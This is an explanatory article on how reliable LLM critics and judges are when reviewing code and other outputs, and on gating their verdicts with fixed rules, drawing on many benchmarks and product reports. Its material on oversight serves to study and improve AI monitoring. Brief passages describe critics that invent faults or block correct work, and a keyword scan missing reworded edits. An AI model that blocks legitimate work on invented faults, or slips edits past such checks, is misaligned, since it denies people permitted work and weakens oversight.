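# How reliable LLM critics are, and how to gate their verdicts with rules

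## What an LLM critic does and what a gate changes

An LLM critic is a language model that reads another system's output, reports faults in it and may say whether the output should pass. The output can be a code change, a contract clause or a chatbot's reply. One reported fault is a *finding*. The decision on the whole output is the *verdict*: pass, block or undetermined. Critics usually work from a *rubric*, the criteria and rules that someone has written for them in ordinary language. A *gate* is a fixed rule that runs as code outside the critic and decides what effect a finding or a verdict has. A model can misread a rubric or give it too little weight. A computer executes a gate the same way every time, including when the gate is wrong. (Models that mainly score or compare outputs usually go by the name of "judges".)

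*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), by researchers at OpenAI, was an early test of the idea. Contractors inserted bugs into code, then rated each critique on whether it caught the inserted bug and whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks. On code with naturally occurring model errors, raters preferred the trained critic's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, according to the summary in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026). The critics also invented bugs, but a person working with a critic invented fewer than the critic alone.

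Critics have spread since then because people cannot read everything that models now write. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows one company where the number of pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase, which a colleague traditionally reviews before they merge) grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%, so critics partly replaced human reviewers there. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that work on AI. Among operators of agent fleets, the share of pull requests that a second human formally reviewed fell from about 50% at the start of 2024 to below 30%.

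Critics also produce a lot of output. By October 2025, OpenAI's code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, 2025). In the developer survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of respondents checked whether AI comments on the pull requests they reviewed were valid. Reviewers have evidently shifted some of their attention from the code to the critic's comments about it.

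### Three findings on one code change

Suppose a coding agent opens a pull request that adds a nightly job for sending invoices to an accounting service. A critic reads the change and returns three findings:

- The database password appears as plain text in `export.py`, line 14. The critic quotes the line.
- Error handling around the upload "may be insufficient". The critic names no line and no input that would fail.
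- The variable `tmp2` on line 31 has an unclear name, and `invoice_rows` would be better.

In the first arrangement, the critic's own verdict decides. One prompt asks for faults and a decision, and the critic gives both in a single answer. It should block because of the password, but nothing guarantees that it will. *LLM-AS-A-JUDGE IS NOT AN ORACLE* (Wahi, 2026) describes a similar real case, in which a judge gave 4 out of 5 to a utility library with hardcoded production credentials and catch-all blocks that silently discarded every error. The judge described the error handling as defensive. If that score had decided whether to merge the code, the credentials would have gone in.

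The critic can also block code that has nothing wrong with it. Suppose the agent moves the password into a secret store and resubmits, and the critic blocks again because of the error handling. The developer can't clear the objection because it identifies nothing to fix. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes models that find non-existent errors in correct code, and more detailed prompts can make this worse. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) reports that the company's first attempt, which used a simple prompt, produced advice to add error handling to functions that already had it, among other problems.

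Now let a gate decide. Before any review takes place, the team writes down a list *L* of categories that may stop a merge, and "hardcoded secret" is on it. The rule is then

$$\text{verdict} = \text{block} \iff \text{some finding } f \text{ has } \text{category}(f) \in L \text{ and } \text{check}(f) = 1,$$

where the check confirms that the quoted text really occurs at the cited line of the change. That quotation and location form the *evidence link*: whatever a critic attaches to a finding so that something other than the critic can check it. A test result or an outside source can serve as well.

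The password is in a listed category and the quotation matches, so it becomes a *blocking finding* and the change stops. The concern about error handling has no evidence link. The naming complaint has one and may well be right, but naming is not on the list. Both become *advisory findings*, which people see but which cannot stop the change. Once the password is removed, the change passes regardless of the critic's overall verdict, and the developer could have predicted this from the rule.

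The same gate can produce the wrong result even when every part of it works as designed. Suppose line 14 is in a test file and the password is a dummy that opens nothing. The category and quotation still match, so the gate stops an acceptable change, which is called a *false block*. Or suppose the vague worry was correct, and the upload code discards network errors and marks unsent invoices as sent. Because the critic could not point to the fault, the gate lets the change through, which is called an *escape*. Escapes also happen when the critic misses a fault entirely, because a gate that only filters findings cannot recover a fault that was never reported.

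The dummy password also exposes a gap in the rubric. If the rubric prohibits hardcoded passwords but does not mention test data, even a perfect reading of it does not settle the verdict. In such an *underdetermined case*, a better critic will not help; someone has to amend the rule. An undetermined verdict, by contrast, is what the system returns when it has no decision to give, for instance because the critic timed out. Someone must then choose what happens to the output. In Anthropic's *Code Review*, which comments on pull requests, a review that fails or times out ends as "neutral" and the merge can go ahead.

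Two measures describe the critic apart from any gate. *Precision* is the share of reported faults that are real, and *recall* is the share of real faults that the critic reports. If the password and the poor name are real faults and the error-handling worry is unfounded, precision is two thirds. If the change also lacks a permission check and has a wrong date range, and the critic reported neither, recall is one half.

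Low precision has a price even when no finding can block. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI weigh what a correct finding saves against the cost of checking it and the harm of a false alarm. If a finding is right with probability *p*, saves *S* when it is right, takes *V* to check and does damage *F* when it is wrong, then showing it to a developer is worth

$$pS - V - (1-p)F.$$

In an invented example, catching a real bug early saves 60 minutes, checking any finding takes 10, and a false alarm does further harm equivalent to 5 minutes by wearing down the reader's patience. Findings then have to be right at least 23% of the time to be worth checking. Remarks like "may be insufficient" could easily be right less often than that, and making them advisory would not make them worth checking.

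A *rationalisation* is a stated reason that fits the critic's verdict but leaves out what caused it. For example, a critic may block a change because the change is long, but give the name `tmp2` as its reason. The term describes behaviour and does not imply intent.

### Four jobs in one prompt

Asking a model to "review this change and approve or reject it" gives it four separate jobs. Code can do part of each, but the share varies widely from one job to another.

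| Job | In the example | What code can do | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a fault | Noticing the password | Match known patterns, run existing tests | Faults for which nobody has written a pattern or test |
| Showing evidence | Quoting line 14 | Confirm that the quotation is there, rerun a test | Whether the quoted line is a fault in its context |
| Rating severity | Ranking a leaked password above a poor name | Look up a severity that people fixed for the category | How much harm this particular instance would do |
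| Deciding the outcome | Stopping the merge | All of it, once people have chosen the rule | Choosing the rule, and settling cases it leaves open |

These jobs are worth separating because a model can do one well and the next badly. In Wahi's library example, the judge identified the error-handling code and could describe it, but misjudged its value. In another of Wahi's cases, about contract review, a clause imposed an illegal 36-month initial term with automatic renewal and also contained a stray semicolon. The agent under test flagged the term, but the judge marked the agent wrong for not flagging the semicolon. Prompting such a judge to look harder would not obviously help, because it had already detected both faults.

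A gate that relies on severity labels can leave more of the decision to the model than it appears to. According to GitHub's documentation for code-quality findings, a severity label shows a developer what to fix first and may also determine whether the change can merge, if an administrator has set a threshold such as "Warning and above". The severity reflects the expected impact of a *rule* across typical code, so people can set it before anyone submits a change. In Anthropic's *Code Review*, the model labels each individual finding as "Important", "Nit" or "Pre-existing". The check itself never blocks a merge, but a repository's owner can write a script that reads the counts and blocks any merge with an Important finding. The script is code, but it acts on labels the model assigned. Owners can add an instruction that naming complaints are "Nit at most", but this goes into the model's prompt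 and has the same weaknesses as any other rubric. A lookup from category to severity, run outside the model, would leave less of the decision to the model, though the model would usually still select the category.

### Who should decide

People who build these systems disagree about whether the critic or a gate should do the last of the four jobs. Much of the disagreement concerns two errors, false blocks and escapes. One could compare the critic and a gate by having each decide on the same set of outputs and counting both errors. Three positions in the literature imply different results for this comparison.

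One holds that critics should only advise while fixed checks decide. Wahi argues for it from months of running loops in which one model rewrites another's instructions to raise a score, and wants the judge "demoted from oracle to advisor". In Wahi's system a proposed edit *p* takes effect only if

$$M(p) \wedge T(p) = 1,$$

where *M* stands for a set of mechanical checks and *T* for the approval of a grading model. The system then keeps the edit only if the measured pass rate on the training cases does not fall. The formula is a little stricter than the slogan. The grading model can still stop an edit by refusing approval, so it keeps a veto; what it has lost is the power to wave through something that the mechanical checks reject. Anthropic's product is closer to pure advice, because no finding blocks anything unless the owner builds a gate. Qodex, another commercial reviewer, sits between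 the two: an owner can switch blocking on, but a finding that the system could not verify never counts towards it. Wahi's evidence is a field report from a single model family, with test suites of 9 to 100 cases, and it includes no comparison of false blocks and escapes with and without the gate.

The opposing view is that stronger reasoning models will follow written rules well enough to decide for themselves. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) takes this view furthest, proposing to replace mandatory human review with sign-off by an independent agent. People would still review high-risk changes, novel architecture and code for which a named person is legally accountable. Monperrus argues that human reviewers faced with large amounts of plausible machine-written code end up approving whatever looks right. He concedes that a model may approve a change without voicing the doubt an unsure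 colleague would have expressed, and that a reviewer from the same model family as the author may share its blind spots. To address the first problem, he proposes requiring several independent agents to agree and training critics to abstain. The essay offers no new experiment, and the sign-off it describes includes test-coverage thresholds and security scans, so it still relies partly on fixed checks.

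Products have moved some way in this direction. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (1 September 2026) announced that an AI reviewer's approval can count towards the approvals a repository requires. The setting is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to chosen file paths. In content moderation, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presented models that classify messages under a written policy the developer supplies at the time of use. The models beat the much larger gpt-5-thinking in OpenAI's internal test, which counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expert label under every policy supplied. OpenAI also reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still do better. Developers decide what to do with each classification.

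*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of known bugs caught by the best review agent rose from 47.7% to 71.9% in five months of 2026. These recall scores show progress at finding faults, but they don't measure whether a model follows a written rule about which faults may block, which is a separate ability.

The remaining position is that fixed rules are brittle and move the error elsewhere. Most of the evidence for it comes from training, where a program or model called a verifier checks a model's answers and rewards the correct ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier mistakes. Rule-based checkers almost never accept a wrong mathematical answer, but on average they reject 7 to 14% of correct ones, often over formatting or notation. On general science questions, they reject 42 to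 65% of correct answers. Unit tests tend instead to accept incorrect programs, and language models used as verifiers also lean towards accepting. On one mathematics benchmark, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Because the rule-based checker had lower error rates of both kinds on that benchmark, the brittleness of rules is not by itself a sufficient reason to use a model instead.

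*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) finds that rule-based verifiers reject more correct answers as the models under test get stronger. Model-based verifiers are more accurate on a fixed set of answers but easier to game in training. The paper recommends rules where they are both precise and complete, and a hybrid elsewhere. Wahi also concedes that the mechanical scan for edits that tell a model to read files matches only listed phrasings, so it misses an edit that has the same effect in other words.

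Errors in a rule can also be hard to see. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes how a team built automatic checks for coding agents that revive old software, then audited the checks and found 28 defects. Twenty-four of the defects made the checks reject correct work. The team had first blamed the model in 27 of the 28 cases.

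## Measuring a critic before giving it power

When a gate acts on a critic's verdicts, the critic's mistakes affect the people whose work the gate blocks. Before connecting them, a team should know how often the critic misses real faults and how often it objects to outputs that have none.

The first step is to collect outputs of the kind the critic will review. Some should contain known faults, with a note of what each fault is and where it occurs, and others should be clean as far as careful people can tell. Without clean outputs, the test can't detect false alarms, and a critic that flagged everything would get a perfect score. None of these outputs should be used to tune the critic's prompt, because a prompt can fit its tuning examples too closely.

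The next step is to run the critic on each output several times, with the model version, prompt and settings it will have in use, because verdicts vary between runs. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, the same 82 items twice, and the verdict changed on 11. This matters for a gate because authors can resubmit. If the critic catches a certain fault in 70% of runs, someone who submits the same code up to three times has about a two-in-three chance of getting it through.

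The next step is to count missed faults and false alarms. On a faulty output, the critic has missed the known fault unless one of its findings describes it. An objection to a variable name on the line above does not count. On a clean output, every finding that the gate would allow to block the output is a false alarm. Someone should read those findings before counting them, because the output may turn out to be faulty.

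The last step is to break the counts down by category and severity. The gate in the invoice example blocks on hardcoded secrets, so the team needs the critic's error rates for that category. A good overall average could hide high ones. The breakdown requires many outputs. If a critic catches 45 of 50 known faults, its true recall could be from about 79% to 96% (a 95% confidence interval), and spreading those 50 faults evenly over ten categories would leave only five in each. If the critic raises no false alarms on *n* clean outputs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. It makes sense to start with the few categories that the team wants the gate to block on.

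### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a critic reviews 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are faulty. It flags 90% of the faulty outputs and 6% of the clean ones. That gives 45 true alarms and, from the 950 clean outputs, 57 false ones. Precision is 45 out of 102, or 44%, so more than half of the outputs it would stop are fine. Another five faulty outputs go through unflagged. (Precision here counts flagged outputs instead of single findings, but the arithmetic is the same.)

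In general, if π is the share of outputs that are faulty, *r* the share of faulty outputs that the critic flags and *a* the share of clean outputs that it flags,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)a}.$$

The same critic would have a precision of 94% on a test set where half of the outputs are faulty, but 13% in use, where one in a hundred is. A benchmark's precision figure is a poor guide to a critic's precision on a team's own work unless faults are equally common in both. The rates *r* and *a* carry over better, and the team can combine them with an estimate of π from a sample of its recent outputs to estimate precision on its own work.

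To reach 90% precision in the original example, the critic could flag only about 5 of the 950 clean outputs, or roughly 0.5%. By the 3/*n* rule, it takes about 600 clean outputs without a single false alarm to show that a critic's false-alarm rate is that low. Long rubrics make such a low rate harder to reach. If a critic checks ten rules separately, with a 6% chance of a false alarm on each and independent errors, 46% of clean outputs will get at least one false alarm.

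### Planted faults, natural faults and human labels

A team can get known faults by planting them in good work, collecting ones that occurred naturally, or asking experts to label outputs. Planting gives the most control, because the team knows exactly what each fault is and can plant as many of one kind, such as hardcoded passwords, as it needs. But the planted faults may differ from the ones that models or developers actually make. Qodo, which sells a code reviewer, concedes this weakness in *AI code review benchmarks*, where it describes its own test of 100 merged pull requests with 580 planted issues. The original code may also contain faults that nobody planted, and if the critic reports one, a careless team will count it as a false alarm.

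Natural faults avoid the problem of realism. Greptile, another vendor, took 50 pull requests that fixed bugs and traced each bug back to the change that introduced it. This method can only find bugs that somebody eventually noticed. According to Qodo, Greptile's test also has one target bug per pull request and ignores unrelated false alarms, so it measures only recall. A third vendor, Augment, later reviewed the same set by hand and added more known faults. Vendors' results need caution in any case, as DeepSource, also a vendor, suggests in the title of *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins*.

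Human labels are the only option for qualities that no test can settle, such as whether code is maintainable, but they are noisy. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests and 47 human-written ones that their projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written ones, and METR reports each model's score as a percentage of this baseline. A team that tests a critic against one maintainer's verdicts will penalise it for disagreeing where a second maintainer might also have disagreed.

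DeepSource tried to build a reference set automatically, using past review comments as labels, but found the comments too noisy because reviewers disagree and teams have different standards. *Evaluating code review agents with ReviewBench* (Hollon, 2026) describes a more laborious method at the software company LangChain, which is to start with comments from trusted reviewers on the company's own code and edit them into concrete issues that a critic should find.

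Labels of "clean" deserve as much suspicion. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* tested a critic on chatbot answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, contractors reread the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor rated flawless answers without a critique, the rating fell that far only 6% of the time. Some of the difference may come from critiques persuading their readers, and some from the critic picking out the worst answers. Either way, counting every objection to a "flawless" answer as a false alarm would have underrated this critic.

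A sensible test set combines faults planted in the categories where the critic may block an output, any natural faults in the team's records, and clean outputs that two people have checked separately.

### What planted bugs showed in 2024

The critic in that study was CriticGPT, a model in the GPT-4 family that OpenAI trained mostly on code with planted bugs. Contractors planted a bug in code that ChatGPT had written and described it as if they had caught it in review. To keep the bugs difficult, they had to check that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. Contractors then compared four critiques of the same code without knowing who or what had written each.

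Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience wrote the human critiques, spending about 50 minutes on each. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT still caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. Raters preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, compared with 63% on natural bugs. The choice of reference set probably explains part of this gap, because the natural bugs had all been obvious enough for a person to spot before, while the planted ones were harder for people and more severe on average.

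Critiques written by people contained far fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than the models' critiques, and CriticGPT produced fewer of these than ChatGPT. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique produced more of them than people working alone but fewer than CriticGPT, and were about as thorough as CriticGPT. They often deleted its comments and less often added new ones.

The researchers also found that critiques with more claims caught more bugs and invented more. They turned this into a setting that someone can adjust without retraining the critic. The system generates 28 candidate critiques, a second model estimates how highly people would rate each one, and the system picks the candidate with the largest value of

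$$\text{estimated rating} + \lambda \times \text{number of quoted passages}.$$

A larger λ favours longer critiques, with higher recall and lower precision. The study left open which value is best. For a gate, the best value depends on how much harm a false block does compared with an escape, so measuring the critic alone can't determine it. A vendor can raise a critic's recall just by making it report more problems, so a comparison between two critics is fair only if they have similar false-alarm rates or are both measured at several settings.

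CriticGPT reviewed short pieces of code, without other files to consult. Models have improved a lot since then, but false claims are still a problem. *CR-Bench*, a later benchmark, tested two frontier models in two kinds of code-review agent and found that these agents can produce a lot of noise for each useful finding.

### Checking one rule against a long output

A critic that works from a rubric often has to decide only whether an output meets one written requirement, which is a narrower job than finding bugs. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a benchmark that measures how reliably LLMs do this. It has 2,458 cases, each with an output, one rubric item and a human label for whether the output satisfies the item. In 1,615 cases the output is a research report, with an average length of about 7,100 tokens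 (words or pieces of words). In the other 843 it is a record of a coding agent at work, with an average length of 49,400 tokens. Two groups of people labelled every case independently. They agreed on 90.4% of the cases and rechecked the rest.

The score is balanced accuracy, which averages how often a model recognises a satisfied requirement and how often it recognises a violated one. Of 18 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest on research reports, with 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 scored highest on coding records, with 89.4%. The human annotators averaged 94.5% on the reports and 90.5% on the coding records when compared with the final labels, so the best models were about as accurate as trained people. Newer models may do better.

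Human-level accuracy can still be too low for a gate. If GPT-5.4 were right 89.4% of the time on both violated and satisfied requirements, and 5% of requirements were violated, only 31% of the requirements it flagged would actually be violated. The benchmark's headline score combines errors on violated and satisfied requirements, so a team has to look at the two error rates separately.

The results by category justify the advice to break down the counts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83.0% on coding overall, but 87.8% on planning requirements and 72.1% on tool-use requirements. A team that wanted to block agents for misusing tools would overestimate the relevant score by about 11 points if it relied on the overall figure.

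In many of the mistakes, models either accepted an output that met only part of a requirement or added demands that the rubric did not contain. In one example, which the paper condenses from a real case, an assistant has a hidden instruction never to reveal passwords or keys. A user asks for a key, and the assistant refuses, saying that the workspace "has a strict SECRETS_MUST_NOT_BE_EXPOSED rule". Under the rubric, the judge had to decide whether the assistant avoided disclosing its hidden instructions. The judge answered yes because the assistant had kept the key secret, and overlooked that the refusal disclosed the instruction.

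A model's strictness also varied from task to task. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding records, where it often treated optional conditions as requirements, and lenient on research reports, where it accepted near-matches. A model's strictness on one task is therefore poor evidence of how strict it will be on another.

Small changes to the prompt changed the scores substantially. Peng and colleagues tested six models on a fifth of the cases with a strict prompt that demanded explicit and complete satisfaction. On coding records, it raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. They conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt, but Kimi K2.6 had the best coding score of the six, so the pattern does not always hold. A team that edits its critic's prompt should measure the critic again.

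### One criterion per call or the whole rubric

Giving a model the whole rubric at once is cheaper than resending the same output for every item. On RuVerBench's research reports, combining items had small and mixed effects on accuracy. On coding records, every model that Peng and colleagues tested lost accuracy once a call contained four or five items, often by ten points or more.

Rao and Callison-Burch found much less at stake. They compared ordinary LLM judges with two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and no written explanation. The main LLM judges were cheaper models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All of them judged the same 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, taken from seven benchmarks with human ratings. The texts included essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers.

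Decision models always read the whole rubric, so the researchers tested the LLM judges both with the whole rubric and with a separate call for each criterion. Using the whole rubric cut the cost of the OpenAI and Google judges by about 45% and hardly changed how the LLM judges compared with Jev. Jev was significantly less accurate in 4 of 27 comparisons when the LLM judges took one criterion at a time, and in 3 of 27 when they took all of them together. These results most likely differ from RuVerBench's because of text length. The longest text on the graded scales had 1,114 words, while evidence in a coding record may be scattered over tens of thousands of tokens. Separate calls seem worth paying for when agent records are long, and a team with short outputs can test whether it needs them.

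Across both ways of presenting the rubric, the LLM judges cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models, yet each decision model was significantly worse in at most 6 of the 27 comparisons. On HelpSteer2, a set of rated chatbot replies, a rule that gave constant answers regardless of the input matched the human rating 60.0% of the time, while the three cheaper LLM judges matched it 39.2% to 54.6% of the time. Such a rule takes very little effort to run alongside a critic, and a critic that can't beat it should not be used to make decisions.

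### Findings that nobody wrote down

In a bug-hunting benchmark, unlike in RuVerBench, a critic may report a real fault that is missing from the reference set. *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) describes GitHub's attempt to deal with this problem. (LangChain's benchmark of the same name is unrelated.) According to Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test*, GitHub chose 219 pull requests from 187 public repositories in 19 programming languages. It deliberately underrepresented tiny changes because review matters more on larger ones.

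GitHub collected candidate findings from human reviewers, later code changes, analysis tools and AI models. It then merged findings that described the same issue and assessed them against a shared rubric. Those that passed form the "golden set". The "grounded" scores are precision and recall against this set. For the "augmented" scores, an AI judge also decides whether each finding outside the set is valid.

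Suppose a critic reports ten findings, of which five match the golden set, three are real but missing from it, and two are wrong. The critic's grounded precision is only 50%, because the three real findings missing from the set count as errors. Its augmented precision is 80% if the AI judge assesses every finding correctly, but 100% if the judge also accepts the two wrong ones. Augmented precision is fairer to the critic, but it depends on another model that may have the same weaknesses. GitHub uses grounded recall as its main measure for comparing systems and keeps the augmented scores for assessing a system on its own. Grounded recall is also incomplete, since its total leaves out any fault that no human, tool or model proposed.

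Users can filter the results by severity and category and choose how to weigh precision *P* against recall *R* in a combined score,

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{\beta^2P+R}.$$

A β below 1 favours precision over recall, and a β above 1 does the reverse. A team choosing a critic whose findings may block would usually want a β below 1, on the severe categories only. In each full evaluation, GitHub runs the agent three times over all 219 pull requests. It uses the results to choose which changes to try in production, where it makes the final assessment.

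### Why a second critic may add little

How much a second critic helps when the first is unreliable depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. The table pairs the invented critic from the base-rate example with a second that has identical error rates, and compares two extremes. In one, the critics' errors are unrelated. In the other, the second critic repeats 90% of the first one's errors, both misses and false alarms.

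| Rule for flagging an output | Errors | Faulty outputs flagged (of 50) | Clean outputs flagged (of 950) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First critic alone | n/a | 45 | 57 | 44% |
| Either critic flags it | Unrelated | 49.5 | 111 | 31% |
| Either critic flags it | 90% repeated | 45.5 | 63 | 42% |
| Both critics flag it | Unrelated | 40.5 | 3 | 92% |
| Both critics flag it | 90% repeated | 44.5 | 51 | 46% |

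If the two critics' errors are unrelated, requiring both to agree removes nearly all false alarms and loses fewer than five faults. If they mostly make the same errors, adding the second critic changes almost nothing under either rule, and their agreement gives false reassurance.

Rao and Callison-Burch measured how often critics make the same errors. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of seven sets of texts with graded ratings, and compared these 84 errors with the answers of the three cheaper LLM judges. The LLM judge had given the same wrong answer in 96.0% of cases. They estimated that coincidence would produce 50.3%, based on how often each judge gave that answer on other texts with the same criterion and the same human label. For the Decider's confident errors, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer in 86.5% of cases, compared with 47.9% expected by coincidence. More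 expensive models from the same three companies mostly repeated the errors too.

Some of these "errors" may come from faulty labels. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on texts with several human raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. The raters may also have followed conventions that the written criteria left out, which would make every judge err in the same direction. But the judges repeated errors even on items where all raters agreed, so doubtful labels cannot fully explain the errors.

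Peng and colleagues appear to report the opposite. Among Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, the sets of errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding records. These numbers cover all errors, not just the most confident ones, and RuVerBench excludes ambiguous requirements, which judges might misread in the same way. If overlap means the errors two models share as a proportion of all the errors either makes, unrelated errors at these models' rates would overlap by only about 4 to 7%. Strong models therefore seem to make mostly different errors when the requirement is clear, but to share more of them than they would by chance.

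Asking the same model several times is a weaker remedy. On RuVerBench, a majority vote over repeated runs of one model helped, especially on coding records, but most of the improvement came within the first three to five votes. Voting cancels random variation between runs, but it can't correct a model that misreads a rule every time. In Rao and Callison-Burch's data, no panel vote among different judges was significantly more accurate than the best single judge. Sending Jev's uncertain cases to one of the three cheaper LLM judges gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even when the researchers chose the confidence threshold knowing the correct answers.

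Combining critics helps more when they search for faults than when they judge a given item, because one may look where another did not. On GitHub's benchmark, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of critical bugs at a budget of $3 per review, while the best single-model setup caught 61.3%, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026). Voting can remove this advantage, because it can discard a real bug that only one reviewer noticed. The cheapest tier of GitHub's product has this risk, since it runs four reviewers and publishes a finding only when enough of them report it.

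Before paying for a second critic, a team can use its own reference set to check whether the critic would help. It can count how many of the first critic's errors the second avoids and how many new errors the second makes. The second critic's overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these counts, because two critics that are each right 90% of the time may fail on exactly the same outputs.

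## Why written rules do not bind a critic

Error rates show how often a critic gives the wrong verdict, but not why, and the repair depends on the cause. Suppose the team in the invoice example relies on a rubric instead of a gate. The rubric tells the critic to block hardcoded passwords, and the critic blocks a change because of the dummy password in a test file. The team wanted that change to pass. There are four ways this could have happened:

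- The rubric is silent. It prohibits hardcoded passwords and has no rule about test data.
- The rubric is ambiguous. It exempts "test code", and the password is in a script that developers run by hand to try out the upload. Some people would call that test code and others wouldn't.
- The rule is clear, but something outweighs it. The rubric exempts every file under `tests/`, and the file is there. The critic blocks the change anyway, perhaps because most of the text it learned from treats a plain-text password as serious wherever it occurs.
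- The rule gets lost. The same exemption is number 43 of 60 rules. The critic applies it when the prompt contains no other rule, and misses it in the full rubric.

The critic's review may look identical in all four cases. When the rubric doesn't cover a case or is ambiguous about it, the rubric doesn't determine the verdict, and the critic has filled a gap that the team left. The critic has departed from what the rubric requires only in the other two cases.

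Clear rules can fail because a rubric is text in the model's prompt, next to the output under review. The model bases its verdict on all of that text and on its training, and no separate step checks the verdict against the rubric. A written rule changes how likely each verdict is, by an amount that varies with the model, the rule and the case.

### A test that tells the causes apart

When a critic gets a case wrong, its explanation is a poor guide to the cause. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) points out that LLM judges tend to produce sensible-looking output whether or not they are right. It is safer to look for the cause by rerunning the case and changing one thing at a time.

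| What to do | Result | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have two people decide the case separately and mark the words in the rubric that settle it | Neither finds such words | Silent rubric | Add a rule |
| The same | They mark words but reach different verdicts | Ambiguous rubric | Define the term, with examples on both sides of the line |
| Give the critic only the relevant rule and the facts in plain words ("the password is in `tests/test_export.py`") | It still blocks | Something outweighs the rule | Let code make this decision |
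| Give it the whole rubric and the same plain facts | It blocks again, having passed the case before | The rule gets lost | Put fewer rules in each call |
| Give it the whole rubric and the real code | It blocks only now | It misread the code, or something in the code outweighs the rule | Ask it where the file is, and compare the answer with the verdict |

The two people have to mark the words because they might otherwise agree out of shared habit and overlook that the rubric doesn't cover the case. The steps that involve the critic need repeated runs. If the critic blocks the case in 1 of 20 runs with the rule alone and in 12 of 20 with the whole rubric, the other rules are almost certainly interfering. A difference between 1 of 20 and 3 of 20 would mean little.

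### When the rubric does not settle the case

A rubric can fail to determine a verdict even if each of its criteria is clear. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers to a question about how to get to campus. Answer A names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. Answer B recommends one way and stays within twelve words. The rubric has a criterion for each of these four qualities, so each answer passes two, but it has no weights to decide between them. If the first two criteria have a weight of 0.35 each and the others 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. With the weights reversed, B wins by the same margin. Many rubrics similarly list several qualities and then ask for an overall decision.

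People who notice such a gap may disagree about how to fill it, but LLM judges mostly fill it the same way. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners and 26 LLM judges graded the same 15 answers to questions from a mock Thai bar examination. All used the official grading regulation and a model answer. The regulation does not settle how to grade a candidate who reaches the right conclusion but leaves out the statutory section that decides the matter. Such an answer could count as correct with good reasoning, which earns 7 or 8 points out of 10, or as correct with unusable reasoning, which earns at most 1.

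Three answers to a question about a company director's authority had this problem. Two examiners gave them between 6 and 8 points, and the third gave them 1 or 2. Of the 26 LLM judges, 22 gave grades in or near the more generous range, and three gave grades between the two ranges. One small model came close to the strict examiner's range but did not stay within it. The pattern was the same across model makers, sizes and prices. Examiners and LLM judges agreed closely on the ten answers to the other two questions, where the regulation does settle the grade.

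Three answers are a small sample, and the strict examiner was outnumbered among the humans too. But the result is a reason not to treat agreement between critics as a sign that a rubric is clear. A team that ran several of these judges on the disputed answers would have seen nearly all of them agree, and had no reason to suspect that a qualified examiner read the regulation differently. Choosing the judge that agrees best with a human panel makes this problem worse, because it favors the majority's reading.

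The words that a rubric does contain can be ambiguous. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes terms with several separate meanings from terms with a blurred boundary. "Harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. "Tall" has one meaning, but no particular height at which it begins to apply. In a code rubric, "secret" might or might not include an internal server address, while "adequate error handling" has a blurred boundary. Terms with several meanings need a list of what counts, and terms with a blurred boundary need worked examples near it.

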